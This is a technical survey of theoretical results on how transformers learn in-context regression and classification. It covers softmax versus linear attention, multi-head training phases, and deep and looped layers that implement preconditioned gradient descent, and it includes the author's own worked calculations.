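*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) extends the result to nonlinear functions and to features that are well separated but not perpendicular. The functions share a Lipschitz constant $\beta$, which limits how much the output changes per unit of distance. For each feature, there must also be another feature where the function's value differs by about as much as $\beta$ allows. After training, the matching examples again receive nearly all the attention. The proof treats slightly noisy copies of a feature as exact copies.

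Their step count for steep functions looks too low. The theorem gives an upper bound of about $K/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach a loss of order $\varepsilon^2$. But by their gradient formula, each step raises the matching score by about $\eta/K$ times the current loss. Halving the attention on the wrong examples requires the score to rise by $\log 2$, so the last halving alone takes about $K/(\eta\varepsilon^2)$ steps. This affects the speed of training but not where the attention ends up. In their experiments with cosine functions and four features, a small Transformer block with a feedforward network also learned to put nearly all its attention on the matching examples.

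*One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that gradient descent can train one softmax layer to write out intermediate steps and predict from the inputs nearest the query, even if none matches it exactly. The value matrix stays fixed during training, and the loss supervises only the first step.

### Several heads and a sudden drop in loss

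Gaussian inputs never repeat exactly, so a head trained on them cannot rely on exact matches. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for such inputs, with noisy labels and separate key, query, value and output matrices. Each label is a vector with one entry per task, up to a rotation, and each task depends on its own block of input coordinates. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many heads as there are tasks and that $d$ and $n$ grow in a fixed proportion.

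Gradient flow on the population loss starts from small weights with a special structure. The key and query weights are equal, the value and output weights already separate the tasks, and for every task one head has a clear lead. Training then has three phases:

- **Warm-up.** The leading head for each task grows faster than the others and extends its lead, but the loss hardly changes.
- **Emergence.** Each leading head takes over its task, and the loss drops suddenly.
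- **Convergence.** The weights approach finite limits exponentially fast.

The wait before the drop is inversely proportional to the initial size of the key-query weight product. Linear attention with separate keys and queries has similar plateaus for the same reason. The theorem covers training only up to a time exponential in the square root of the embedding width, because the proof's approximation errors build up.

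The case of one task and one active head shows why the scores stop growing. Let $A = aI$, and let the noise have variance $\nu$ when the noiseless labels have variance 1. For moderate scores, the average squared error is approximately

$$(1 - pa)^2 + \frac{1 + \nu}{n}\, p^2\, e^{a^2 d}.$$

The first term is the error from predictions that are too small or too large on average. The second comes from random variation between prompts. Larger scores concentrate the attention on fewer examples, effectively about $n\,e^{-a^2 d}$ of them, so less of this variation averages out. With the best $p$ for each $a$, the error becomes

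$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{n\,a^2 e^{-a^2 d}}{1 + \nu}},$$

which is lowest at $a = 1/\sqrt d$. The scores $x_i^\top x_q/\sqrt d$ then have a variance of about 1, and the error is $1/\big(1 + \frac{n}{e\,d\,(1+\nu)}\big)$.

For large $d$, the best layer of linear attention has the same error formula without the factor $e$. A single softmax head therefore needs about 2.7 times as many examples to reach the same error. For $d = 20$ and no noise, the formulas give the following errors, relative to always answering zero:

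| Examples per prompt | One linear layer | One softmax head |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Two softmax heads with opposite scores and opposite value weights could close this gap, because together they approximate linear attention. Substituting such a pair into the loss formula of Chen and colleagues gives the linear layer's error. But their theorem assumes that all value weights start positive, and only the leading head for each task remains active. With one task and two heads, gradient flow therefore converges to suboptimal weights, with up to $e$ times the lowest error. When the number of heads equals the number of tasks, they prove that the error after training is within a constant factor of the lowest in a symmetric class of weights.

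For inputs of equal length, the attention shares are proportional to $\exp(-\frac{a}{2}\lVert x_i - x_q\rVert^2)$, so Chen and colleagues compare the learned rule to kernel smoothing. An ordinary kernel smoother reproduces a constant function exactly, but the trained head multiplies the average by $p$, which is close to $\sqrt d$ for long prompts. At $d = 100$, its output is about ten times too large for a constant function and about ten times too small for a quadratic term. The multiplier is right only for linear functions, so the rule is closer to a gradient step for linear regression than to a general kernel method.

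Chen and colleagues also prove that concentrating attention on a few examples is not optimal for their noisy Gaussian data. They attribute the contrast with Huang and colleagues' result to the orthogonal features and lack of noise in that earlier work. The exact repeats in the earlier data probably matter more, because a lookup that finds $n/K$ copies of the query can still average out the noise in their labels.

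### Classification and kernel gradient descent

In *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. However, their model uses linear attention, and its nonlinearity is the sigmoid $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, applied after attention to turn the output into a probability.

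In the two-class version, each prompt has its own class means $m_0$ and $m_1$, while all prompts share a covariance matrix $\Lambda$. The labels are $-1$ and $+1$, the value weight is fixed at 1, and the predicted probability of the label $+1$ is

$$\sigma(r^\top A\, x_q), \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

Because the sigmoid's argument is linear in $A$, the cross-entropy loss is strictly convex, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to the only minimiser from any starting point. The constant in the convergence rate depends on that starting point. As in Bai and Huang's model, fixing the value weight removes the saddle at zero.

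The minimiser has no explicit formula, but it differs from $2\Lambda^{-1}$ only by terms of order $1/n$. Since $r$ approaches $(m_1 - m_0)/2$ on long prompts, the prediction approaches

$$\sigma\big((m_1 - m_0)^\top \Lambda^{-1} x_q\big).$$

This is the true class probability if $m_0^\top\Lambda^{-1}m_0 = m_1^\top\Lambda^{-1}m_1$, which Shen and colleagues assume in both training and testing. The rule is called linear discriminant analysis. It is also one preconditioned gradient step on the logistic loss, whose gradient at zero is $-r/2$. The layer therefore learns the same kind of algorithm as in linear regression. The theorem also covers more than two classes.

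*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* also proves a linear rate for softmax attention, but it trains the layer to copy a gradient-descent teacher.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, describe softmax classification as kernel gradient descent. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and it equals an inner product between features of the inputs. Gradient descent on a linear model of those features can therefore learn nonlinear functions. Starting from zero, one step on the cross-entropy loss gives each class the score

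$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class}} k(x_i, x_q),$$

up to a constant shared by all classes. For inputs of length one, the Gaussian kernel with width $s$ is proportional to $\exp(x_i^\top x_q/s^2)$. A softmax head can compute the same sums, except that it divides them by the total over all examples.

They interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the context. But this rate also depends on the query, unlike the step size in ordinary gradient descent. "Normalised kernel average" would describe the rule equally well.

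The evidence that training finds this rule comes from experiments. Each prompt contained 100 points on a sphere in five dimensions, divided into five classes. Trained linear layers closely matched one plain gradient step, and trained softmax layers mostly matched one kernel step with a suitable width. Some softmax layers instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels.

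Softmax attention did better than linear attention on this task, mainly because it could learn the kernel's width. A softmax layer with the width fixed at a poor value lost most of this advantage. A kernel step with the best fixed learning rate was about as accurate as full softmax attention, but had a higher loss because its predictions were less confident.

### Long prompts make the two kinds of attention agree

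In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2026) carry the linear convergence theorem over to softmax attention. They use a property of Gaussian distributions. Multiplying a Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$ by $\exp(u^\top x)$, and rescaling it to total one, gives a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean $\Lambda u$. Softmax attention reweights the examples in the same way, with $u = A x_q$. In an infinitely long prompt, the weighted average of the inputs is therefore $\Lambda A x_q$, and the head predicts

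$$\hat y = p\, w^\top \Lambda A\, x_q.$$

Linear attention makes exactly the same prediction in this limit.

To extend this to training on finite prompts, Boursier and Boyer show that the loss and its gradient approach their infinite-prompt versions as $n$ grows. They then train the infinite-prompt model until its loss is almost as low as it will get. Over that fixed period, a softmax model with long enough prompts stays close to the same path. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the softmax model's loss stays low afterward.

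For noiseless linear regression, the theorem guarantees that the final loss is below any chosen $\varepsilon$ if the prompts are long enough. Its conditions are:

- The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and any invertible covariance matrix, whereas Chen and colleagues need uncorrelated inputs.
- The key and query matrices are merged into one.
- Training is gradient flow on the population loss, from the same kind of small structured start as in the linear theorem.
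- The prompt length exceeds a threshold that depends on $\varepsilon$ and that the theorem does not specify.

The threshold could be very high. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the linear theorem's limit for infinite prompts is $A = d^{-1/4} I$ and $p = d^{1/4}$. The scores for a typical query then have variance $\sqrt d$, and by Chen and colleagues' estimate the attention effectively covers about $n\,e^{-\sqrt d}$ examples, or about seven out of 1,000 when $d = 25$.

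For a fixed prompt length, the softmax weights may drift away from the linear solution late in training, because Chen and colleagues' best head for this task has smaller scores, with $a = 1/\sqrt d$, and a larger value weight. Boursier and Boyer prove that the loss ends up low, but not that the weights converge.

In experiments with $d = 5$ and noisy labels, the outputs, gradients and training paths of softmax and linear attention moved closer together as the prompts grew longer. Linear attention had the lower final error at every length tested, by a shrinking margin. This fits the extra factor of $e$ in the softmax error formula. The ranking was the opposite in the classification experiments, where the ability to adjust the kernel's width was useful.

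A long prompt does not by itself make softmax attention linear. Boursier and Boyer's comparison of finite and infinite prompts holds for many input distributions, but their infinite-prompt model is linear because the inputs are Gaussian. If the inputs are instead drawn from $K$ perpendicular features, the matching examples receive a share $e^a/(e^a + K - 1)$ of the attention even in an infinitely long prompt, and training still leads to a lookup.

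## Several layers with separate weights

A single linear attention layer can take only one gradient step on each prompt. A Transformer needs several layers to take several steps, and in an ordinary Transformer each layer has its own weights. Theorists call such layers untied. The hand-made weights described earlier show that $L$ untied linear layers can take $L$ gradient descent steps. The central open case of claim 3 is whether gradient flow reaches such weights when it trains all the layers together, starting from small random values.

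### The loss for L layers

Suppose the weights keep the pattern of the hand-made construction, so that every layer changes only the labels. Layer $\ell$ then has one free $d \times d$ matrix, its preconditioner $A_\ell$. For noiseless labels, the gradient of $R$ at an estimate $w_{\ell-1}$ is $\hat\Lambda(w_{\ell-1} - w)$, where $\hat\Lambda$ is the covariance of the prompt's own inputs and $w$ is the true weight vector. One layer therefore changes the error of the estimate by

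$$w_\ell - w = (I - A_\ell \hat\Lambda)(w_{\ell-1} - w).$$

Each layer multiplies the error by one such factor. The estimate starts at $w_0 = 0$, so the population loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(x_q^\top (I - A_L \hat\Lambda) \cdots (I - A_1 \hat\Lambda)\, w\big)^2\Big].$$

With one layer, this is a quadratic function of $A_1$ with a single minimum. With $L$ layers, it is a polynomial of degree $2L$ in the weights, though it is still quadratic in any one $A_\ell$ if the other layers stay fixed.

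The average over prompts is also harder to compute. The loss contains products of up to $2L$ copies of the random matrix $\hat\Lambda$, and each copy is quadratic in the Gaussian inputs. The standard formula for such averages sums over all ways of pairing the inputs. There are 3 pairings for one layer, 105 for two and 10,395 for three. The matrices $A_\ell$ sit between the copies of $\hat\Lambda$ and usually do not commute with them, so the sum does not simplify to a short expression like the matrix $\Gamma$ in the one-layer theorem.

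All this assumes that most of the weights are frozen. If every entry of $P$ and $Q$ can change, each layer's output is cubic in its input. The loss of a three-layer model is then a polynomial of degree up to 52 in the weights, instead of 6.

A further obstacle is that layers can be interchangeable. If every $A_\ell$ is a multiple of the same matrix, the factors in the product commute, and swapping two layers leaves all predictions unchanged. Ahn and colleagues prove this for preconditioners proportional to the inverse input covariance. A solution with $L$ different step sizes therefore has $L!$ equivalent orderings, which is 6 for three layers and about 479 million for twelve. Between these minima, the loss must have other critical points where training can slow down.

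### An example with two eigenvalues

A small example shows most of these difficulties. It is an original calculation, not a result from the literature.

Suppose the covariance of each prompt has eigenvalue 0.5 in half of the directions and 1.5 in the other half, and a new random rotation determines these directions for every prompt. The prompts are long enough that $\hat\Lambda$ equals this covariance. The components of $w$ are larger in the low-variance directions, just enough that both halves contribute equally to the labels.

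No fixed preconditioner can favour the right directions, because they change from prompt to prompt. Each layer therefore has only a step size $\gamma_\ell$ to choose, with $A_\ell = \gamma_\ell I$. Relative to always answering zero, the mean squared error is

$$M = \tfrac12 \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} (1 - 0.5\,\gamma_\ell)^2 + \tfrac12 \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} (1 - 1.5\,\gamma_\ell)^2.$$

| Layers and step sizes | Residual at 0.5 | Residual at 1.5 | Mean squared error |
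|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, best step 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two layers, best equal steps, about 0.917 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Two layers, steps 2 and 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two layers, both steps 4/3 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

A step of 2 removes all the error in the directions with eigenvalue 0.5, since $1 - 2 \cdot 0.5 = 0$, and a step of 2/3 does the same for eigenvalue 1.5. Two layers can therefore solve the task exactly, with the steps in either order. The loss is not convex, because halfway between these two solutions, where both steps are 4/3, the error is 0.51, which is worse than the best single layer.

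The best pair of equal steps is a critical point, but not a minimum. If one step grows by $\varepsilon$ and the other shrinks by $\varepsilon$, the residual at eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes

$$\big(1 - (\gamma+\varepsilon)\lambda\big)\big(1 - (\gamma-\varepsilon)\lambda\big) = (1 - \gamma\lambda)^2 - \varepsilon^2\lambda^2.$$

Both residuals are positive at $\gamma = 0.917$, so a small $\varepsilon$ shrinks both, and the error falls by about $0.39\,\varepsilon^2$. The error rises if both steps move in the same direction, so the equal-step solution is a saddle. It also rules out gradient dominance over the whole space of weights, because the gradient is zero at that solution while the error is still 0.053.

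Gradient flow on $\frac12 M$ changes the difference between the two steps according to

$$\frac{d(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)}{dt} = (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\; \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[\lambda^2 (1 - \gamma_1\lambda)(1 - \gamma_2\lambda)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ averages over the two eigenvalues. If the steps start equal, they stay equal forever and training ends at the saddle. If they differ slightly, the average is positive and the difference grows. Near the saddle it grows tenfold about every 12 units of time. With starting steps of 0 and 0.001, the error stays within 10% of 0.053 from about $t = 7$ to $t = 30$, and then falls towards zero.

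When the layers are trained one at a time, the first learns a step of 0.8. With that step frozen, the best second step is 4/3, and the error is 0.04. This is better than two equal steps but misses the exact solution, which requires the first layer to change after the second is added. The layer-by-layer softmax analyses cited in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* also leave out this interaction between layers.

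### Training step sizes alone

If each layer has only a step size, the same algebra solves the problem at any depth. Let $p(\lambda) = \prod_\ell (1 - \gamma_\ell \lambda)$ be the residual after $L$ layers. In the long-prompt setting of the example, but with any number of eigenvalues, the loss is an average of $p(\lambda)^2$. If there are at least $L$ different eigenvalues, this average is strictly convex in the coefficients of $p$, although not in the step sizes.

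At a critical point where all the steps differ, small changes to the steps can produce any small change in the coefficients, so the point must be a global minimiser. If two steps coincide, splitting them by $\pm\varepsilon$ lowers the loss, as in the example. Every critical point is therefore either a global minimiser or a saddle with a direction of strict descent. The loss also grows without limit if any step does, so gradient flow stays bounded. From almost every choice of starting steps, it reaches a global minimiser, where all $L$ steps are different.

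Depth alone therefore does not make the problem hard. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, recall an earlier finding that gradient descent on a one-dimensional deep linear network can take time exponential in the depth. Such a network multiplies its weights together, so the gradient of each weight can be tiny when the others are small. In the attention model, every layer adds its output to its input, so the factors $1 - \gamma_\ell\lambda$ start near 1 when the steps are small, and each step receives a substantial gradient from the beginning.

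Real layers have full matrices instead of step sizes. With $d = 5$ and three layers, the preconditioners contain 75 numbers, and the argument covers only a three-dimensional subspace of this 75-dimensional space. It does not show that training turns random matrices into multiples of the identity, or that the larger space has no poor minima.

### Deep critical points that run gradient descent

The main theorem of Ahn and colleagues for several layers concerns the full matrices $A_\ell$. The inputs have a fixed covariance $\Lambda$, and $w$ has covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, so all directions contribute equally to the labels. They study the family of weights

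$$A_\ell = a_\ell\, \Lambda^{-1}, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

with one free number $a_\ell$ per layer. A model in this family takes $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with the inverse input covariance as preconditioner and its own step size in each layer.

In coordinates where the inputs are uncorrelated, randomly rotating the prompt does not change the distribution of prompts. Ahn and colleagues use this symmetry to show that, at any point of the family, changing a layer in any direction has the same first-order effect on the loss as changing its $a_\ell$ by some amount. So if the loss is stationary in the $L$ numbers $a_\ell$, it is also stationary in all $Ld^2$ entries of the preconditioners.

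Their formal statement is slightly weaker. The gradient becomes arbitrarily small within the family but, according to a footnote, may never be exactly zero. For these preconditioners, however, an exact critical point exists, because the loss grows without limit when any $a_\ell$ does and so has a minimum within the family.

The theorem does not establish which critical points training reaches. The family contains both the best unequal steps and the best equal steps, and both give $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, but the best equal steps form a saddle for the same reason as in the two-eigenvalue example. The theorem also does not show that the best member of the family is the best setting of the preconditioners overall.

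Its proof does not follow the path of ordinary training either. For correlated inputs, the gradient at a point of the family is a multiple of $\Lambda$, but staying in the family requires moving along $\Lambda^{-1}$, so plain gradient flow that starts in the family generally leaves it at once. Ahn and colleagues instead construct a path that stays in the family and lowers the loss at least as fast as gradient flow would.

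For two layers with uncorrelated inputs and symmetric preconditioners, there is a global minimiser in which both $A_1$ and $A_2$ are diagonal. The proof first rotates the coordinates until $A_1$ is diagonal. Randomly flipping the signs of the coordinates then leaves the loss unchanged. With $A_1$ fixed, the loss is convex in $A_2$, so averaging $A_2$ over these flips cannot raise the loss, and the average has no off-diagonal entries. The result still allows a separate step size for each coordinate, so it does not establish that the best model runs plain gradient descent.

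Their experiments go further than their theorems. They trained a three-layer linear model with $d = 5$ and $n = 20$, using Adam and batches of 20,000 prompts. The preconditioners started as random Gaussian matrices, and the input covariance had eigenvalues between 0.0625 and 1. In five runs with different covariances, the preconditioners converged to multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$. The step sizes $a_\ell$ in the three layers were about 0.69, 0.43 and 1.71.

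These unequal values are close to what the polynomial argument predicts. In this setting it applies to prompts of any length, with $\lambda$ drawn from the eigenvalues of the prompt's covariance after the change of coordinates. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, random matrix theory gives the distribution of these eigenvalues, and the lowest possible error with $L$ step sizes, relative to always answering zero, works out to

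$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{n}{d} + \left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^2 + \cdots + \left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^L}.$$

For $n/d = 4$, as in the experiment, the calculation gives:

| Layers | Error with best equal steps | Error with best unequal steps | Best unequal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.57, 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.51, 0.80, 1.84 |

The trained steps are all somewhat smaller than the predicted 0.51, 0.80 and 1.84. Small dimensions explain at least part of the gap. With one layer, the best step for $d = 5$ and $n = 20$ is 0.77 instead of 0.80. In this experiment, training from a random start found different steps for different layers rather than the symmetric saddle.

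Ahn and colleagues also let each layer change the inputs, by adding a trainable $d \times d$ block to $P$. They prove that this larger model has near-critical points where the new blocks are multiples of the identity. For uncorrelated inputs, the model then runs the GD++ method described earlier. In an experiment with $n = 10$, the step sizes grew from 0.38 in the first layer to 2.4 in the second and 9.6 in the third. The first two layers rescale the inputs to make the later problems easier, which allows longer steps. Because each layer now receives different inputs, the layers can no longer be reordered freely.

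### Untied layers that start equal

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, follow the training of untied layers over time. As in the two-eigenvalue example, a random rotation changes the input covariance from prompt to prompt. They show that if every preconditioner starts as a multiple of the identity, it stays a multiple of the identity under gradient flow on the population loss, so each layer has only a step size to learn. Because the noiseless loss does not depend on the order of the layers, layers with equal step sizes receive equal gradients and stay equal.

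From such a start, the untied model behaves exactly like a looped Transformer, which applies one block $L$ times, if the untied model's learning rate is $L$ times larger. The rate must be larger because the looped model's shared weight receives gradients from all $L$ uses. Any result about training the looped model therefore applies to the untied one. Simulations that started the weights of all the steps at zero confirmed that the weights stayed equal.

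Bordelon and colleagues argue that training should lead to a symmetric solution because the loss is symmetric. The two-eigenvalue example shows that this depends on exactly where training starts. The loss there is also symmetric, but its minimisers have unequal steps, 2 and 2/3. Training ends at an error of 0.053 if the steps start out equal, but continues to an error of zero if they start out differing by 0.001.

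Ordinary training would not keep the layers equal, for two reasons. First, the gradients of two equal layers differ on a single prompt and agree only after averaging over all rotations. Any finite batch therefore pushes the layers slightly apart, and the gap grows near the saddle. Second, practical models start from random values, which differ between layers. Bordelon and colleagues can start at exactly zero because they train merged matrices. If the key, query and value weights were separate and all started at zero, every gradient would vanish and the weights would never change.

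The equal start also affects how much depth appears to help. For inputs whose variances follow a power law, Bordelon and colleagues find that the final error falls like $L^{-\beta}$ when width, prompt length and training time are unlimited, which is the rate of $L$ equal gradient steps. The exponent $\beta$ is smaller when more of the signal lies in low-variance directions. The standard theory of polynomial methods for linear equations shows that with the best unequal steps, the error falls at least as fast as $L^{-2\beta}$. For $\beta = 1$, cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many layers with equal steps, but about three times as many with the best unequal ones. The law for untied layers could therefore change once training leaves the symmetric path.

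They also used Adam to train softmax Transformers with separate weights in each layer, and greater depth again improved predictions. Depth therefore helps in a more realistic model, but we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the layers take equal steps, or gradient steps at all.

### Reducing a deep model to one or two numbers

Another way to get a convergence theorem is to tie the layers together and train very few weights. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, do this for prompts that combine two kinds of data, such as images and text. A hidden number $u_i$ determines the label of example $i$ and also appears, with added noise, in both sets of features. With the two sets stacked into one input vector, the model is

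$$x_i = u_i\, m + \text{noise}, \qquad y_i = \zeta\, u_i,$$

where the vector $m$ and the number $\zeta$ change from prompt to prompt. The input covariance is $I + mm^\top$. Its largest eigenvalue, $1 + \lVert m \rVert^2$, also changes between prompts, so no fixed preconditioner suits them all. Barnfield and colleagues prove that a single attention layer, linear or softmax, cannot reach the best possible predictor even on infinitely long prompts.

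Their deep model has $L$ linear cross-attention layers, which compare an evolving set of features $F_\ell$ with the original inputs $X$. A final self-attention layer makes the prediction. In the simplest version, all the cross-attention layers share one trainable number $\alpha$:

$$F_\ell = (I - \alpha \hat\Lambda)\, F_{\ell-1} + \alpha X, \qquad F_0 = 0.$$

Repeating this update gives

$$F_L = \big(I - (I - \alpha\hat\Lambda)^L\big)\, \hat\Lambda^{-1} X.$$

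For small enough $\alpha$, the features approach $\hat\Lambda^{-1}X$, so the model inverts each prompt's own covariance step by step. On long prompts, it makes the same prediction as $L$ gradient steps with step size $\alpha$.

They prove that gradient flow on $\alpha$ converges. As the depth grows, its limit approaches

$$\alpha^* = \frac{2}{2 + \underline{m} + \overline{m}},$$

where $\underline{m}$ and $\overline{m}$ are the smallest and largest possible values of $\lVert m \rVert^2$. This is the classical best fixed step for gradient descent when the eigenvalue can lie anywhere between $1 + \underline{m}$ and $1 + \overline{m}$. If $\lVert m \rVert^2$ ranges from 1 to 3, for example, $\alpha^*$ is 1/3, and each layer shrinks the error in the relevant direction at least threefold.

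This theorem identifies the algorithm, but mainly because the architecture can implement no other. Every value of $\alpha$ gives gradient descent with equal steps, so training only sets the step size. The optimality result is also weaker than it sounds, because with infinitely many layers any $\alpha$ between 0 and $2/(1 + \overline{m})$ (0.5 in the example) gives the best predictor. Training makes the error fall faster with depth.

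A second theorem covers training with two shared coefficients, one for $X$ and one for the attention term. The loss is then no longer convex, and the proof requires training to start with the attention coefficient in the range where the iteration converges and the coefficient of $X$ at the value that best matches it. Even before training, such a model reaches the best predictor in the limit of infinite depth.

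Barnfield and colleagues tested layers with separate weights only in experiments, using step sizes, diagonal matrices or full matrices as the trainable weights. The models still learned to invert the prompt's covariance, which supports their account of what the layers compute. The average step in each layer also stayed close to $\alpha^*$, but this is harder to interpret because layers that start out equal can stay nearly equal for a long time near a saddle point.

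### Infinitely wide and infinitely deep models

One can also add weights instead of removing them, using so many that training avoids bad regions. In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) study softmax attention with a continuum of layers and a distribution of heads in each layer. They fix the key matrices, which does not limit what the model can compute, and add a bias to the queries. They then train all the layers together by gradient flow on a finite set of $N$ prompts.

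Their convergence theorem depends on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how small changes to the weights change the model's outputs. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the part of this kernel that comes from the value matrices, averaged over the layers at the start. If it is positive, changes to the value matrices can move the outputs on the training prompts in any direction. Barboni and colleagues prove that if the initial training loss is below

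$$C \left(\frac{\lambda_0}{N}\right)^3$$

for a certain constant $C$, the loss falls exponentially to zero and the weights converge. The proof establishes gradient dominance in a small region around the start, and the low initial loss ensures that training never leaves that region.

The condition is strict, because doubling the number of prompts would lower the permitted initial loss by a factor of eight even if $\lambda_0$ stayed the same. Barboni and colleagues show that, with suitable starting weights, the kernel is positive for almost all finite sets of tokens, but this does not make the initial loss small.

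The theorem also does not distinguish learning an algorithm from memorising answers, because it does not require the correct answers to different prompts to follow a common rule. Training would fit arbitrary numbers just as well, provided they were close enough to the model's initial outputs. Zero training loss on $N$ regression prompts therefore does not imply that the model runs gradient descent or can answer a new prompt.

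Petit and colleagues do not need a small initial loss, but they study only one softmax attention layer with infinitely many heads. They prove that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimiser. This requires some technical assumptions and a starting distribution of heads that covers the whole space of weights. They show that near any non-optimal solution, there is an "escape region" where the weights of some heads would grow forever. The starting distribution always puts some heads there, and their growth contradicts convergence.

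If the loss is the population loss for in-context regression, the theorem would extend results about the global minimiser to the trained model, which is the step from claim 2 to claim 3. But it assumes convergence and does not describe the minimiser. For squared error, all global minimisers of such a layer make the same predictions on the training distribution, because the prediction is linear in the distribution of heads. Very different sets of heads can still produce those predictions.

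There is also little reason to expect the minimiser to be a gradient step. Pairs of softmax heads can approximate linear attention, so an infinitely wide softmax layer can do at least as well as the best linear layer. It can also represent many other functions of the prompt that may predict better. In the one-layer linear theorem, the minimiser is a gradient step because the architecture is too limited to represent a better predictor, and infinite width removes that limit.

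## Looped Transformers: sharing one set of weights across steps

A looped Transformer applies the same block at every step, as gradient descent repeats a single update. With separate layers, $L$ steps in $d$ dimensions need $L$ preconditioners with $d^2$ entries each, while a looped model uses one preconditioner $A$ for all of them. For $d = 10$ and $L = 20$, looping reduces the number of entries from 2,000 to 100.

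Sharing weights also turns the best solution with equal step sizes from a saddle point of the loss into its minimum, because a looped model cannot make its steps unequal. In the earlier example with two eigenvalues, the loss is convex in the shared step size, so gradient flow reaches this minimum from any starting point. However, the looped model is less accurate, since only unequal steps can bring the error to zero.

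### One preconditioner for every loop

Gatmiry and colleagues study looped linear attention on noiseless regression prompts. The inputs have covariance $\Lambda$, and $w$ has covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. Most weights stay frozen at the values of the hand-made construction, which leaves a matrix $A$ and a vector $u$:

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ u^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

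Each loop subtracts the attention output from the current tokens. The vector $u$ mixes the inputs into the labels. As in the one-layer case, the symmetry between $w$ and $-w$ means that this can only add error, so the best $u$ is zero. Each loop then multiplies the error of the estimate by $I - A\hat\Lambda$, where $\hat\Lambda$ is the covariance of the prompt's own inputs. For the average squared error, without the factor ½, Gatmiry and colleagues obtain

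$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big((I - A^{1/2}\hat\Lambda A^{1/2})^{2L}\big)\Big].$$

The formula is exact if $A$ is a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$. For other symmetric matrices, it is slightly too low because the derivation replaces the covariance of the query and of $w$ with that of the prompt. For example, with one loop, $d = 2$, $n = 10$, uncorrelated inputs and $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, it gives 1.2 instead of 1.3. The error vanishes for long prompts.

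*Context Collapse* (2026) describes the learned block as necessarily running exactly $L$ iterations of gradient descent. This is correct, but mainly because the frozen weights prevent it from running any other algorithm. Once $u$ is zero, every $A$ gives $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, so training only has to find a good preconditioner.

### The minimiser and the path to it

The first theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues establishes claim 2 for this model. If

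$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n} \le 2^{-2L},$$

then every global minimiser has $u = 0$ and satisfies

$$(1 - c)\,\Lambda^{-1} \preceq A \preceq (1 + c)\,\Lambda^{-1}, \qquad c = 8\left(\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\right)^{1/(2L)}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ compares the two matrices in every direction. As the prompts grow longer, $c$ shrinks to zero and $A$ approaches the inverse covariance.

Their second theorem concerns training, and so claim 3. It requires uncorrelated inputs with unit variance ($\Lambda = I$) and keeps $u$ fixed at zero. The proof rests on a form of gradient dominance,

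$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(A) \rVert^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{16}\, \mathcal{L}(A)^{(2L-1)/L},$$

which holds as long as the loss is not too small.

The exponent is easiest to understand for infinitely long prompts. If $A$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the loss is then $\sum_i (1 - \lambda_i)^{2L}$ and the squared gradient is $4L^2 \sum_i (1 - \lambda_i)^{4L-2}$. When all eigenvalues are equally far from 1, the squared gradient is proportional to the loss raised to the power $(4L-2)/(2L)$, which equals $(2L-1)/L$. For one loop the exponent is 1, as in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, and the loss falls exponentially. For more loops it lies between 1 and 2, so the squared gradient fades faster than the loss. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient, so it falls only like a power of time. From $A = 0$, the exact solution for infinitely long prompts is

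$$1 - \lambda(t) = \big(1 + 4L(L-1)\,t\big)^{-1/(2L-2)}, \qquad \frac{\mathcal{L}(t)}{\mathcal{L}(0)} = \big(1 + 4L(L-1)\,t\big)^{-L/(L-1)}.$$

With two loops the loss therefore falls like $1/t^2$, and with many loops almost like $1/t$.

A low loss is also weaker evidence that the preconditioner is close to ideal when the model has more loops. A two-loop model whose loss has fallen to 0.01% of its starting value has eigenvalues of 0.9, close to the ideal value of 1. A ten-loop model reaches the same loss with eigenvalues of 0.37, because it shrinks the error by 37% ten times.

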